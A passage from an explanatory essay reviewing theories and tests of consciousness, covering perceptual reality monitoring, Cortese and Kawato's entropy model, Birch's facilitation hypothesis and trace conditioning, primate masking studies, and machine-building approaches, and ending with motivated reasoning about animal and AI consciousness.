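Such a monitor could stop once the ratio of signal to noise reaches a set threshold. Suppose the noise in each glimpse of the shape in the grass is independent, and the signal in a single glimpse is half as strong as the noise. Averaging n glimpses improves the ratio by a factor of √n, to 0.5 × √n. If the threshold is 2, the monitor will stop after 16 glimpses. In fog, where the signal might be only a quarter as strong as the noise, it would need 64.

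Fleming and Michel therefore predict that the brain should combine information for longer when signals are unreliable. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023) reports the finding in its title, using the same kind of moving lines as Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues. This counts against the prediction, at least for this display, where we would expect weaker evidence to make integration last longer.

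There is better evidence that confidence affects when people stop looking. In an experiment by Desender, Boldt and Yeung, people's first answers were equally accurate in two conditions, but people were less confident in one of them and more likely to ask for another look in that condition. This suggests that the brain uses an estimate of its own reliability to decide when to stop looking. But people were conscious of the stimuli in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that this estimate makes anything conscious.

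In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters questions the assumption that the monitor picks a single interpretation. Mistaking a shadow for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a shadow, so it may be safer to keep both interpretations open. The monitor could also average the interpretations or switch between them. If it had a prior that the world is stable, all of these procedures might produce the same steady experience, so we can't tell which one it uses from our usually seeing one coherent scene.

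### If simulations are unconscious, why can we imagine things?

Fleming and Michel's account predicts that the simulations involved in planning are mostly unconscious. If people experienced every burst of replay, imagined scenes would constantly compete with what they were seeing. Fleming and Michel cite a brain-scanning study in which replay of earlier pictures seemed to help people update their understanding of a task, independently of conscious experience.

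Fleming and Michel's account is hard to reconcile with Kanai and colleagues' proposal that consciousness is for simulating what isn't there. Fleming and Michel think the brain normally keeps such simulations out of experience, and that consciousness supplies only the scene from which they begin. Both accounts predict that people will plan badly around an obstacle they haven't consciously seen. But if someone consciously sees the obstacle and works out a route around it without experiencing any of the steps, that should be normal according to Fleming and Michel, but it would be a problem for Kanai and colleagues' proposal.

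However, people do consciously imagine things, as when the bus passenger pictures the streets before choosing the bridge. Fleming and Michel's explanation is that the monitor marks such images as real to some degree, and other information then corrects the impression. In experiments they mention, people imagined a pattern while looking for a faint one. The imagined and real signals seemed to combine, and people's judgements about what was real depended on the total strength. People with exceptionally vivid imagery also seem more prone to hallucinations.

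These findings support the idea that the brain distinguishes perception from imagination partly by strength. But if the monitor is supposed to keep the two apart, every conscious daydream is a partial failure. Fleming and Michel come close to accepting this when they suggest that people who have no conscious imagery may be "optimal" at reality monitoring. These people can do well in tasks that others solve by picturing things, so the tasks may not require conscious images. Still, it is hard to believe that the passenger's picture of the streets is a mistake that contributes nothing to her choice.

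### A more detailed reality monitor

"Estimate how reliable each signal is" still describes a task, not an algorithm. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) proposes a more specific procedure. Kawato and Cortese mainly wanted to explain how animals can learn complicated tasks from so few attempts, and suggested that consciousness and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thoughts, might be part of the answer. *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (Cortese and Kawato, 2024) sets out how the procedure would work.

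The network consists of many modules, arranged in levels from detailed to abstract. Each module pairs an inference model with a generative model, which work much like an autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The inference model might go from patches of light to "bus", and the generative model from "bus" back to predicted patches. The difference between the predicted patches and the real ones is the module's prediction error. If it is small, the module has probably found a good interpretation. Modules that deal with movement, memory and reward have prediction errors too.

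A gating network in the prefrontal cortex compares these errors and gives each module a share of the responsibility, using a function called a softmax. In a simple version, if E is a module's error,

responsibility = e^(−E) ÷ (the sum of e^(−E) over all the modules).

The shares add up to 1, and a module with a smaller error gets a larger share. The full version also multiplies each term by a prior for how relevant the module is likely to be, based on evolution and experience. Cortese and Kawato identify metacognition with these responsibilities, and because there are many, they predict that people can judge their confidence about several things at once, such as the colour and movement of the same object.

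They connect consciousness with a single number, the entropy of the responsibilities, which measures how evenly the modules share them. If λ stands for a module's share, the entropy is

S = −(the sum of λ × ln λ over all the modules).

Low entropy means that one or very few modules have most of the responsibility, and the brain is then conscious of what they represent. If entropy is high, no interpretation dominates and nothing becomes conscious.

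Suppose the bus passenger sees a shape through a misted window, and three modules interpret it as a bus, a van and a shopfront. With equal priors, the numbers might come out like this:

| Errors for bus, van and shopfront | Responsibilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4 | 91%, 4.5%, 4.5% | 0.37 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
| 10, 13, 13 | 91%, 4.5%, 4.5% | 0.37 |

In the first case, "bus" fits much better than the alternatives, so she sees a bus. In the second, all three interpretations fit equally well, and she has no clear experience of any of them. The third case is a problem for this simple version. All three interpretations fit very badly, but "bus" still fits better than the others by the same margin as in the first case, so the entropy is just as low. This happens because the softmax depends only on how well each interpretation fits relative to the others. Cortese and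 Kawato expect large errors to produce high entropy and no experience, so the model would need something more, such as a module for "none of these".

It is also unclear how the entropy would distinguish perception from imagination. A vivid memory of a bus could win just as decisively as the sight of one. Cortese and Kawato relate their network to a type of AI system in which one part generates fake pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. Hakwan Lau and Samuel Gershman have separately suggested that the prefrontal cortex does something like what the second part does. That would be a way to tell perception from imagination, but it is an additional mechanism that the formula for entropy doesn't include.

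The network does explain why consciousness might help with learning. The brain receives far too much information to try every combination of details and actions. It can make the problem small enough to learn quickly by selecting a few abstract summaries and linking them over time. Cortese and Kawato think most learning from rewards is unconscious, and that consciousness is necessary only for very large problems that involve several senses and levels of abstraction. Pressing a button in response to one of two symbols is a small problem, so their account doesn't obviously explain why people failed to learn it when the symbols were hidden.

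The network is hard to test because researchers generally can't observe the paired models in a brain, and don't know where one module ends and another begins or how the brain makes its summaries. Cortese and Kawato propose estimating the responsibilities and entropy by fitting the model to people's behaviour, then looking for matching activity in brain scans. They also suggest training people to raise or lower the estimated entropy in their prefrontal cortex, to see whether this changes how often they report things that aren't there. No change in these reports would be evidence against their theory.

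### Could all this happen without consciousness?

Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig helped run the experiment with the moving lines, but they reject Fleming and Michel's account of what consciousness is for. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, they argue that planning, reality monitoring and deciding when to stop looking can all be done without consciousness, which might leave consciousness with no effects. For example, the simulated prey planned its escape, though presumably nobody thinks it was conscious, and a spreadsheet could calculate the entropy of three modules.

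As with the philosopher's zombie, this doesn't show that consciousness is useless in people. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a reality monitor makes a state conscious, because anyone who makes that claim has to explain why marking a signal as real should produce an experience rather than an unconscious label.

Fleming and Michel defend the connection as the best explanation of several facts about experience. The brain can hold traces of many pictures at once. In one study, researchers could still detect a picture from people's brain activity up to a second after it appeared in a rapid stream, although people presumably experienced only one picture at a time. A monitor that selected one set of signals would explain this. It would also explain why conscious experience is so convincing. A straight stick in water still looks bent even when we know it is straight, whereas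 blindsight patients never insist that what they guess correctly is really there.

These are good reasons to think that something in the brain selects the signals we believe. But much of this evidence concerns what people report, judge and act on, which Block would count as access. Global workspace theory could also explain the single picture in the rapid stream without assuming that the brain judges what is real, because it has a mechanism that lets one signal win and suppresses its competitors.

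A more distinctive prediction is that bursts of replay should begin only once someone is confident enough about what she is seeing. Desender, Boldt and Yeung varied people's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same. Researchers could test the prediction by using this method and recording people's brain activity as they plan a route. If replay depended on accuracy but not on confidence, it would be hard to maintain that a reality monitor controls when planning can start.

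## Can animals, unresponsive patients or machines test these hypotheses?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from adults who can say what they experienced. Bees, sea slugs and unresponsive patients can't do that, so researchers rely on their behaviour and their brains. If consciousness helps people learn in a particular way, an animal that learns in the same way may be conscious too. And if something that clearly isn't conscious learns that way, consciousness can't be necessary for that kind of learning. Both arguments are limited because nobody has an independent way to tell which animals, patients or machines are conscious.

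### A cluster of abilities

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Birch (2020) rejects two obvious approaches, one of which is to apply a theory developed for people to animals. In global workspace theory, for example, the human workspace delivers information to systems for language, planning, memory and much else. A bee lacks some of these systems, and the theory gives no way to decide how many an animal could lack and still be conscious.

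The other approach is to rely on similar behaviour instead of a theory. If pain makes people avoid hot stoves, perhaps it also explains why an animal avoids things that harm it. But Birch points out that a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid things, and so can a rat's spinal cord after researchers have disconnected it from the brain. Anyone who attributes pain to the rat but not to its spinal cord needs a reason for treating them differently, and that reason will involve some theory of consciousness.

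As a compromise, Birch proposes the facilitation hypothesis, which is that consciously perceiving a stimulus "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" involving that stimulus. This assumes that consciousness does something for cognition, but not that any particular theory is right. It doesn't require that these abilities be impossible without consciousness, so a single case of one occurring without awareness wouldn't refute it.

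Birch suggests three abilities that might belong to the cluster. One is trace conditioning.

Another is rapid reversal learning, which means quickly adjusting when a cue starts to predict the opposite of what it used to. In an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea, people saw arrowheads pointing left or right, then indicated which side a target was on. Even when a mask hid the arrowheads, they biased people towards the side they pointed to. But only people who saw the arrowheads learned to use them to predict the target's side, and adjusted within 100 trials when the experimenters reversed the relationship. This is stronger evidence than most, because the hidden arrowheads clearly had some effect on people who failed to learn from them.

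The remaining candidate is learning to connect stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The evidence is mixed. Watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable people hear, and in one experiment this effect vanished when flashing patterns hid the lips from awareness. In a later experiment, people reportedly learned to connect hidden pictures with hidden sounds. Birch suspects that some of them consciously heard a sound but couldn't recognise it as a spoken name.

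If a bee could do only one of these things, a sceptic could say that it did so unconsciously. Birch therefore wants to know whether the abilities appear and disappear together. An experimenter could mask a picture, making it harder for a bee to perceive, by showing another one straight after it. At a certain setting of the mask, the bee might lose all three abilities but keep simpler ones such as delay conditioning. Birch thinks this would support the conclusions that the three abilities depend on consciousness and that the mask removes it. Researchers could also check whether species that evolved one of the abilities usually evolved the others.

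The proposal improves on looking for a single sign of consciousness, but the human evidence doesn't fit it neatly. The best-known experiments on trace conditioning tested awareness of the rule linking the stimuli, whereas the facilitation hypothesis concerns awareness of the stimulus itself, so hiding a picture from a bee would not repeat them. Several laboratories have also found that awareness matters in delay conditioning. As Birch says, this doesn't count against the idea that consciousness helps with trace conditioning. But it would mean that delay conditioning can't serve as the simple ability that remains when the stimulus is masked.

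A mask also weakens the signal, and demanding kinds of learning may need a stronger signal than simple ones. The bee could therefore lose all three abilities at once for a reason unrelated to consciousness. The test would be more convincing if the hidden picture still strongly affected the bee's behaviour, as the hidden arrowheads affected people's.

### Learning almost anything

Trace conditioning is also part of a broader proposal by the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. They suggest that consciousness evolved along with unlimited associative learning, the ability to learn an almost endless variety of associations. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) describes what this ability involves.

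An animal with this ability can learn about combinations of features, even new ones with no built-in meaning. For example, it can learn that a blue square brings sugar when neither blue things nor squares do so by themselves. It can then learn that a certain smell predicts the blue square, and so predicts sugar indirectly. It can also connect the square with sugar that arrives only after the square has gone, and revise the square's value if it starts to bring something bitter. Just 20 features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so evolution could hardly have prepared the animal for each one.

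Ginsburg and Jablonka later argued, in a paper with Birch, that such learning requires several capacities that many researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness. These capacities include selective attention, making information available across the brain, combining information over time, and distinguishing oneself from the world. Trace conditioning depends on some of the same capacities, because the animal has to keep a representation of a stimulus after it ends and connect it with what happens next.

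### Sea slugs, sleepers and patients

If trace conditioning requires consciousness, then even sea slugs and fruit flies are conscious. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011), in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, discuss the sea slug *Aplysia*, which can acquire trace conditioning using only a few neurons. Fruit flies can acquire it too, and according to research that Gottlieb cites, they can connect events up to 20 seconds apart. Another study he cites found trace conditioning in sleeping people, but they may have been conscious, since sleepers sometimes dream.

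Bekinschtein and colleagues had also tested 13 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Such patients are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness, such as following people with their eyes or responding to words. The researchers played them two tones, one of which was followed, after half a second of silence, by a puff of air to the eye. Two patients learned to respond to that tone before the puff came, but not to the other tone. Four more responded to both tones.

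The patients who showed learning went on to regain awareness, and Bekinschtein and colleagues believe these patients were already partly conscious during the test but unable to move voluntarily. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol learned nothing.

This may well be right about some of the patients, but the evidence is limited. The four who responded to both tones might have become jumpier, which leaves two clear cases. If each patient had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or more of the 13 would pass about 14% of the time. The later recoveries make luck less likely, although those patients may simply have had less brain damage. The volunteers are also an imperfect comparison, because propofol makes people unresponsive and disrupts much of the brain's activity, so it could prevent learning in ways unrelated to experience.

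The sea slug findings could mean that slugs are conscious. They could also mean that trace conditioning doesn't need consciousness even in people, and that awareness merely tends to accompany it. Or people may use a conscious process to do something that slugs do unconsciously.

Bekinschtein and colleagues prefer the last of these explanations. They compare trace conditioning to flight, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Rabbits and people need the hippocampus, which slugs don't have, to learn across a gap. Flashing lights stop mice from learning when there is a gap between the tone and the shock, but not when the shock follows immediately, much as a distracting task affects people. So mammals may share a process that depends on attention, and slugs may use something simpler.

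That is plausible, but it means that trace conditioning can't be a test of consciousness by itself. We would also have to know how the creature learns the association. The patients had human brains, which is a reason to think they learned the way other people do, but a damaged brain might learn differently. Bekinschtein and colleagues also say that slugs lack the flexibility typical of conscious learning. If so, an animal can have one of the abilities without the rest, which is a problem for the idea that they form a cluster.

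Failing the test is even harder to interpret. Some healthy people know that a puff is coming and still don't blink early, so Bekinschtein and colleagues don't treat a failure as evidence that a patient is unconscious. Researchers disagree about animals, as *Can a marker approach exclude?* explains. Some think that animals without signs of consciousness probably aren't conscious, while others think we can't conclude anything from the absence of these signs. The answer presumably depends on the sign. If an animal couldn't do something that nearly every conscious creature can do, that would be strong evidence that it isn't conscious, but nobody knows which abilities are that common.

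### Would every theory accept the evidence?

Birch hopes that supporters of different theories can agree on what to look for, but Gottlieb argues that they wouldn't agree about trace conditioning, which is learning to link two events separated by a gap in time. To learn the link, people need to pay attention and hold the first event in working memory. Many researchers think this amounts to having the event in the global workspace. So whether trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness depends on whether having an event in the workspace is evidence of consciousness.

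Gottlieb requires evidence to do more than make a conclusion likely. If a man takes his wife's birth control pills, it is very likely that he won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. Similarly, he thinks that trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if there is probably an explanatory connection between them. He then asks whether the main theories allow one:

| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Is there a connection with the workspace? |
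|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Being in the workspace | Yes |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | A mechanism that marks it as showing the world | Plausibly |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals returning from later visual areas to earlier ones | No |
| Higher-order thought theory | The creature representing itself as having the perception | No |
| Integrated information theory | Being part of the brain's most integrated activity | Doubtful |

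If fruit flies have a workspace, supporters of global workspace theory would count that as evidence that flies are conscious, but supporters of higher-order thought theory would not. On the higher-order theory, a fly would need a concept of itself and of its own mental states to be conscious, and there is no sign that it has either.

Gottlieb is right that a test can depend on a theory without mentioning it. But if experiments on people showed that a cluster of abilities reliably depended on awareness, theories that could not explain this would become less credible. Trace conditioning is currently a poor example of such evidence, mainly because the human results are disputed. Gottlieb also accepts that a sign supported by only two theories might justify precautions, given how many insects people kill in farming.

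### Monkeys and a misleading square

In 2021, Ben-Haim and colleagues published a test that doesn't involve trace conditioning, which Gutfreund (2024) describes in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*. Rhesus monkeys earned a reward by looking at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the circle appeared, a square flashed on the opposite side, so an animal that understood this could predict where the circle would be.

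When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys used it to find the circle faster than they did without a square. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, it slowed them down because it drew their attention to the wrong side. People showed the same pattern, and they reported seeing the square when it helped them but not when it slowed them down.

The brief square had an effect even though it was unseen, so the monkeys' brains must have registered it. The effect was in the wrong direction, as it was for the blindsight patient GY.

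Gutfreund nevertheless calls the argument circular. We want to know whether an animal that responds like a person also has experiences like a person's, and the experiment only shows that it responds like one. "Circular" seems too strong. In people, the switch from a harmful to a helpful effect accompanies reported experience. Monkeys have similar brains, so it is reasonable to think a similar process produces the switch in them. This analogy makes consciousness in monkeys more likely but doesn't prove it.

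Gutfreund also raises the more specific objection that a long-lasting stimulus is more likely to enter working memory, where it can help the animal override a reflex. One square lasted more than 20 times as long as the other, so the longer one might have this effect whether or not the animal consciously experienced it.

He makes a similar objection to a study in which crows had to indicate whether a faint stimulus had appeared. The activity of certain neurons matched the crows' answers even when the stimulus was the same, and the researchers called this a sign of sensory consciousness. But any brain that decides between "there" and "not there" must have some activity that differs between the two decisions.

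Gutfreund concludes that science can never settle whether animals are conscious, but experiments could still put the facilitation hypothesis to a harder test. For example, researchers could vary how long the square lasts and find the shortest duration that helps each monkey. They could then check whether rapid reversal learning and learning between senses begin at about the same duration in the same monkey. If those abilities appeared at very different durations, that would be evidence against a single cluster.

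### Building the proposed functions

Researchers can choose the procedure a machine runs instead of having to infer it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) connects three theories of consciousness with the ability to learn new tasks. It uses AI researcher François Chollet's account of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure. By this definition, if two players start with the same advantages and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent.

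Each theory describes something that could make learning more efficient. A global workspace lets one part of a system use what another has learned. Generating information lets a system practise without acting, as in Kanai's earlier proposal. A system with a model of its own attention can change what it attends to when the task changes.

Juliani and colleagues think people need all three for mental time travel, which means imagining oneself in another situation while knowing that it is imagined. They describe several steps leading up to it. Our bus passenger can learn from today's journey as it happens. She can also replay yesterday's journey in her head, or try out other routes through the same streets. In full mental time travel, she could imagine commuting to a job she doesn't have in a city she has never visited.

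By 2022, researchers had built programs that replay stored experiences, and others that search through possible actions using a learned model of their surroundings. One simple system combined a generative model with a workspace and could handle new situations in small grid worlds. A system combining all three theories had only been proposed. Juliani and colleagues expected that a system capable of mental time travel in a complex world would learn much more efficiently than the AI of that time.

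They also mention another route to general intelligence, training larger models on more data. If that works, a separate workspace or model of attention may not be needed. Or a large model may develop something equivalent during training, without anyone designing it. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell which, because good performance would be compatible with both.

Juliani and colleagues call mental time travel a kind of Turing test for access consciousness. They limit their argument to this kind of consciousness, so a machine that passed the test might still experience nothing.

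### Looking for a self in a simulation

Stephen Fitz's *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* proposes using a much simpler world, such as the Game of Life, which is a grid of black and white cells. Small neural networks would try to predict how the cells change.

Training penalises a network by −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened. A network that gives white a 90% probability gets a penalty of 0.11 if the cell turns white and 2.30 if it turns black.

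The networks exchange messages that are too short to include everything a network represents. Fitz thinks this restriction is essential because it forces the networks to model one another and develop a shared language. He equates the resulting model of the whole group with a self.

He suggests measuring this with topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features such as holes. Each network is represented by a point, and a line joins two points when those networks can interpret each other's signals. Three networks that can do this only in pairs form a triangle with a hole in the middle. If they also share information that exists only among all three, the hole is filled. Fitz proposes that a more conscious system would have fewer holes.

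The holes may be a useful measure of how well a group coordinates, but they can't measure consciousness by themselves. A single network is one point, and a point has no holes, so it would get a perfect score without communicating with anything. Fitz would also look for other properties, including whether the system represents itself and whether the group's organisation lasts and has effects. He would still need a reason to think that a system with all these properties has experiences.

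If the planned simulations produce a lasting model of the group, they will show that communication between small predictors can produce a self-model. If no such model appears, that would be evidence against this way of producing one, but perhaps not against the broader hypothesis that the right computation would be conscious.

### What would a working machine show?

Every attempt to test these hypotheses by building a machine faces the same difficulty. If the machine performs the proposed function, we learn that its procedure works for that function. To conclude that the machine is conscious, we would also need to know that this procedure is responsible for consciousness in people, and that computational functionalism is true. The machine's success also doesn't show that it isn't conscious.

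Birch's test for animals would be easy to defeat in this way. A programmer could write three small learning routines that receive a signal only when it is stronger than some threshold. Weakening the signal below the threshold would switch off all three at once, while a simpler routine kept working. This program would show the pattern that is supposed to indicate consciousness in a bee, but hardly anyone would think it conscious. The test is more informative about bees because nobody designed them to pass it.

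Building machines can still help rule out hypotheses. If a program with no workspace learned across gaps, reversed what it had learned and connected different senses, we would know that those tasks don't require a workspace in general, although people might still use one for them.

This is becoming a practical problem. In September 2026, Chandaria and colleagues argued that the features theories associate with consciousness closely overlap with those general intelligence needs. They treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle. But if they are right about the overlap, companies that only want more capable AI will keep adding features that some theories count as signs of consciousness. Each new generation of systems will then look like a stronger candidate for consciousness under those theories, even if nobody has learned anything new about what consciousness is.

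In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) expects people to create thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is in dispute before anyone can settle the matter. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including unity and the availability of experiences for reasoning and memory, and argues that we don't know which of them are. In a 2024 survey he cites, 25% of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70% expected it by 2100. These forecasts are not evidence about which machines, if any, will have experiences.

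### Convenient theories

When evidence can't settle a question, people may choose an answer for other reasons. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, a commentary on Fleming and Michel's work, Mazor warns that theories of consciousness may succeed partly because they make existing practices seem acceptable. For example, Fleming and Michel argue that most fish lack conscious vision, which is convenient for people who eat fish, and nobody can check what a fish experiences.

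Mazor thinks the field is vulnerable to motivated reasoning because people have a motive to deny experiences to creatures they harm, and there is little evidence to contradict them when those creatures can't report anything. The motive arises because people generally care about others to the extent that they think those others have experiences. In one experiment, people attributed fewer mental capacities to cows and sheep when they expected to eat meat afterwards than when they expected to eat fruit. Descartes openly said that his view of animals as unconscious machines absolved people of any crime in killing and eating them.

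The same could happen with AI. Mazor notes that a wave of new theories restricting consciousness to living things has arrived just as people are worrying about what we would owe to conscious machines. He accepts that there may be good reasons to believe these theories, as there may be for Fleming and Michel's view of fish. A theory's convenience doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully.

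Bias can also run in the other direction, because people who love a dog or have become attached to a chatbot have a motive to believe that it has feelings. Researchers could reduce both kinds of bias by deciding which abilities count as signs of consciousness, and how much weight each deserves, before they test the animal or machine.
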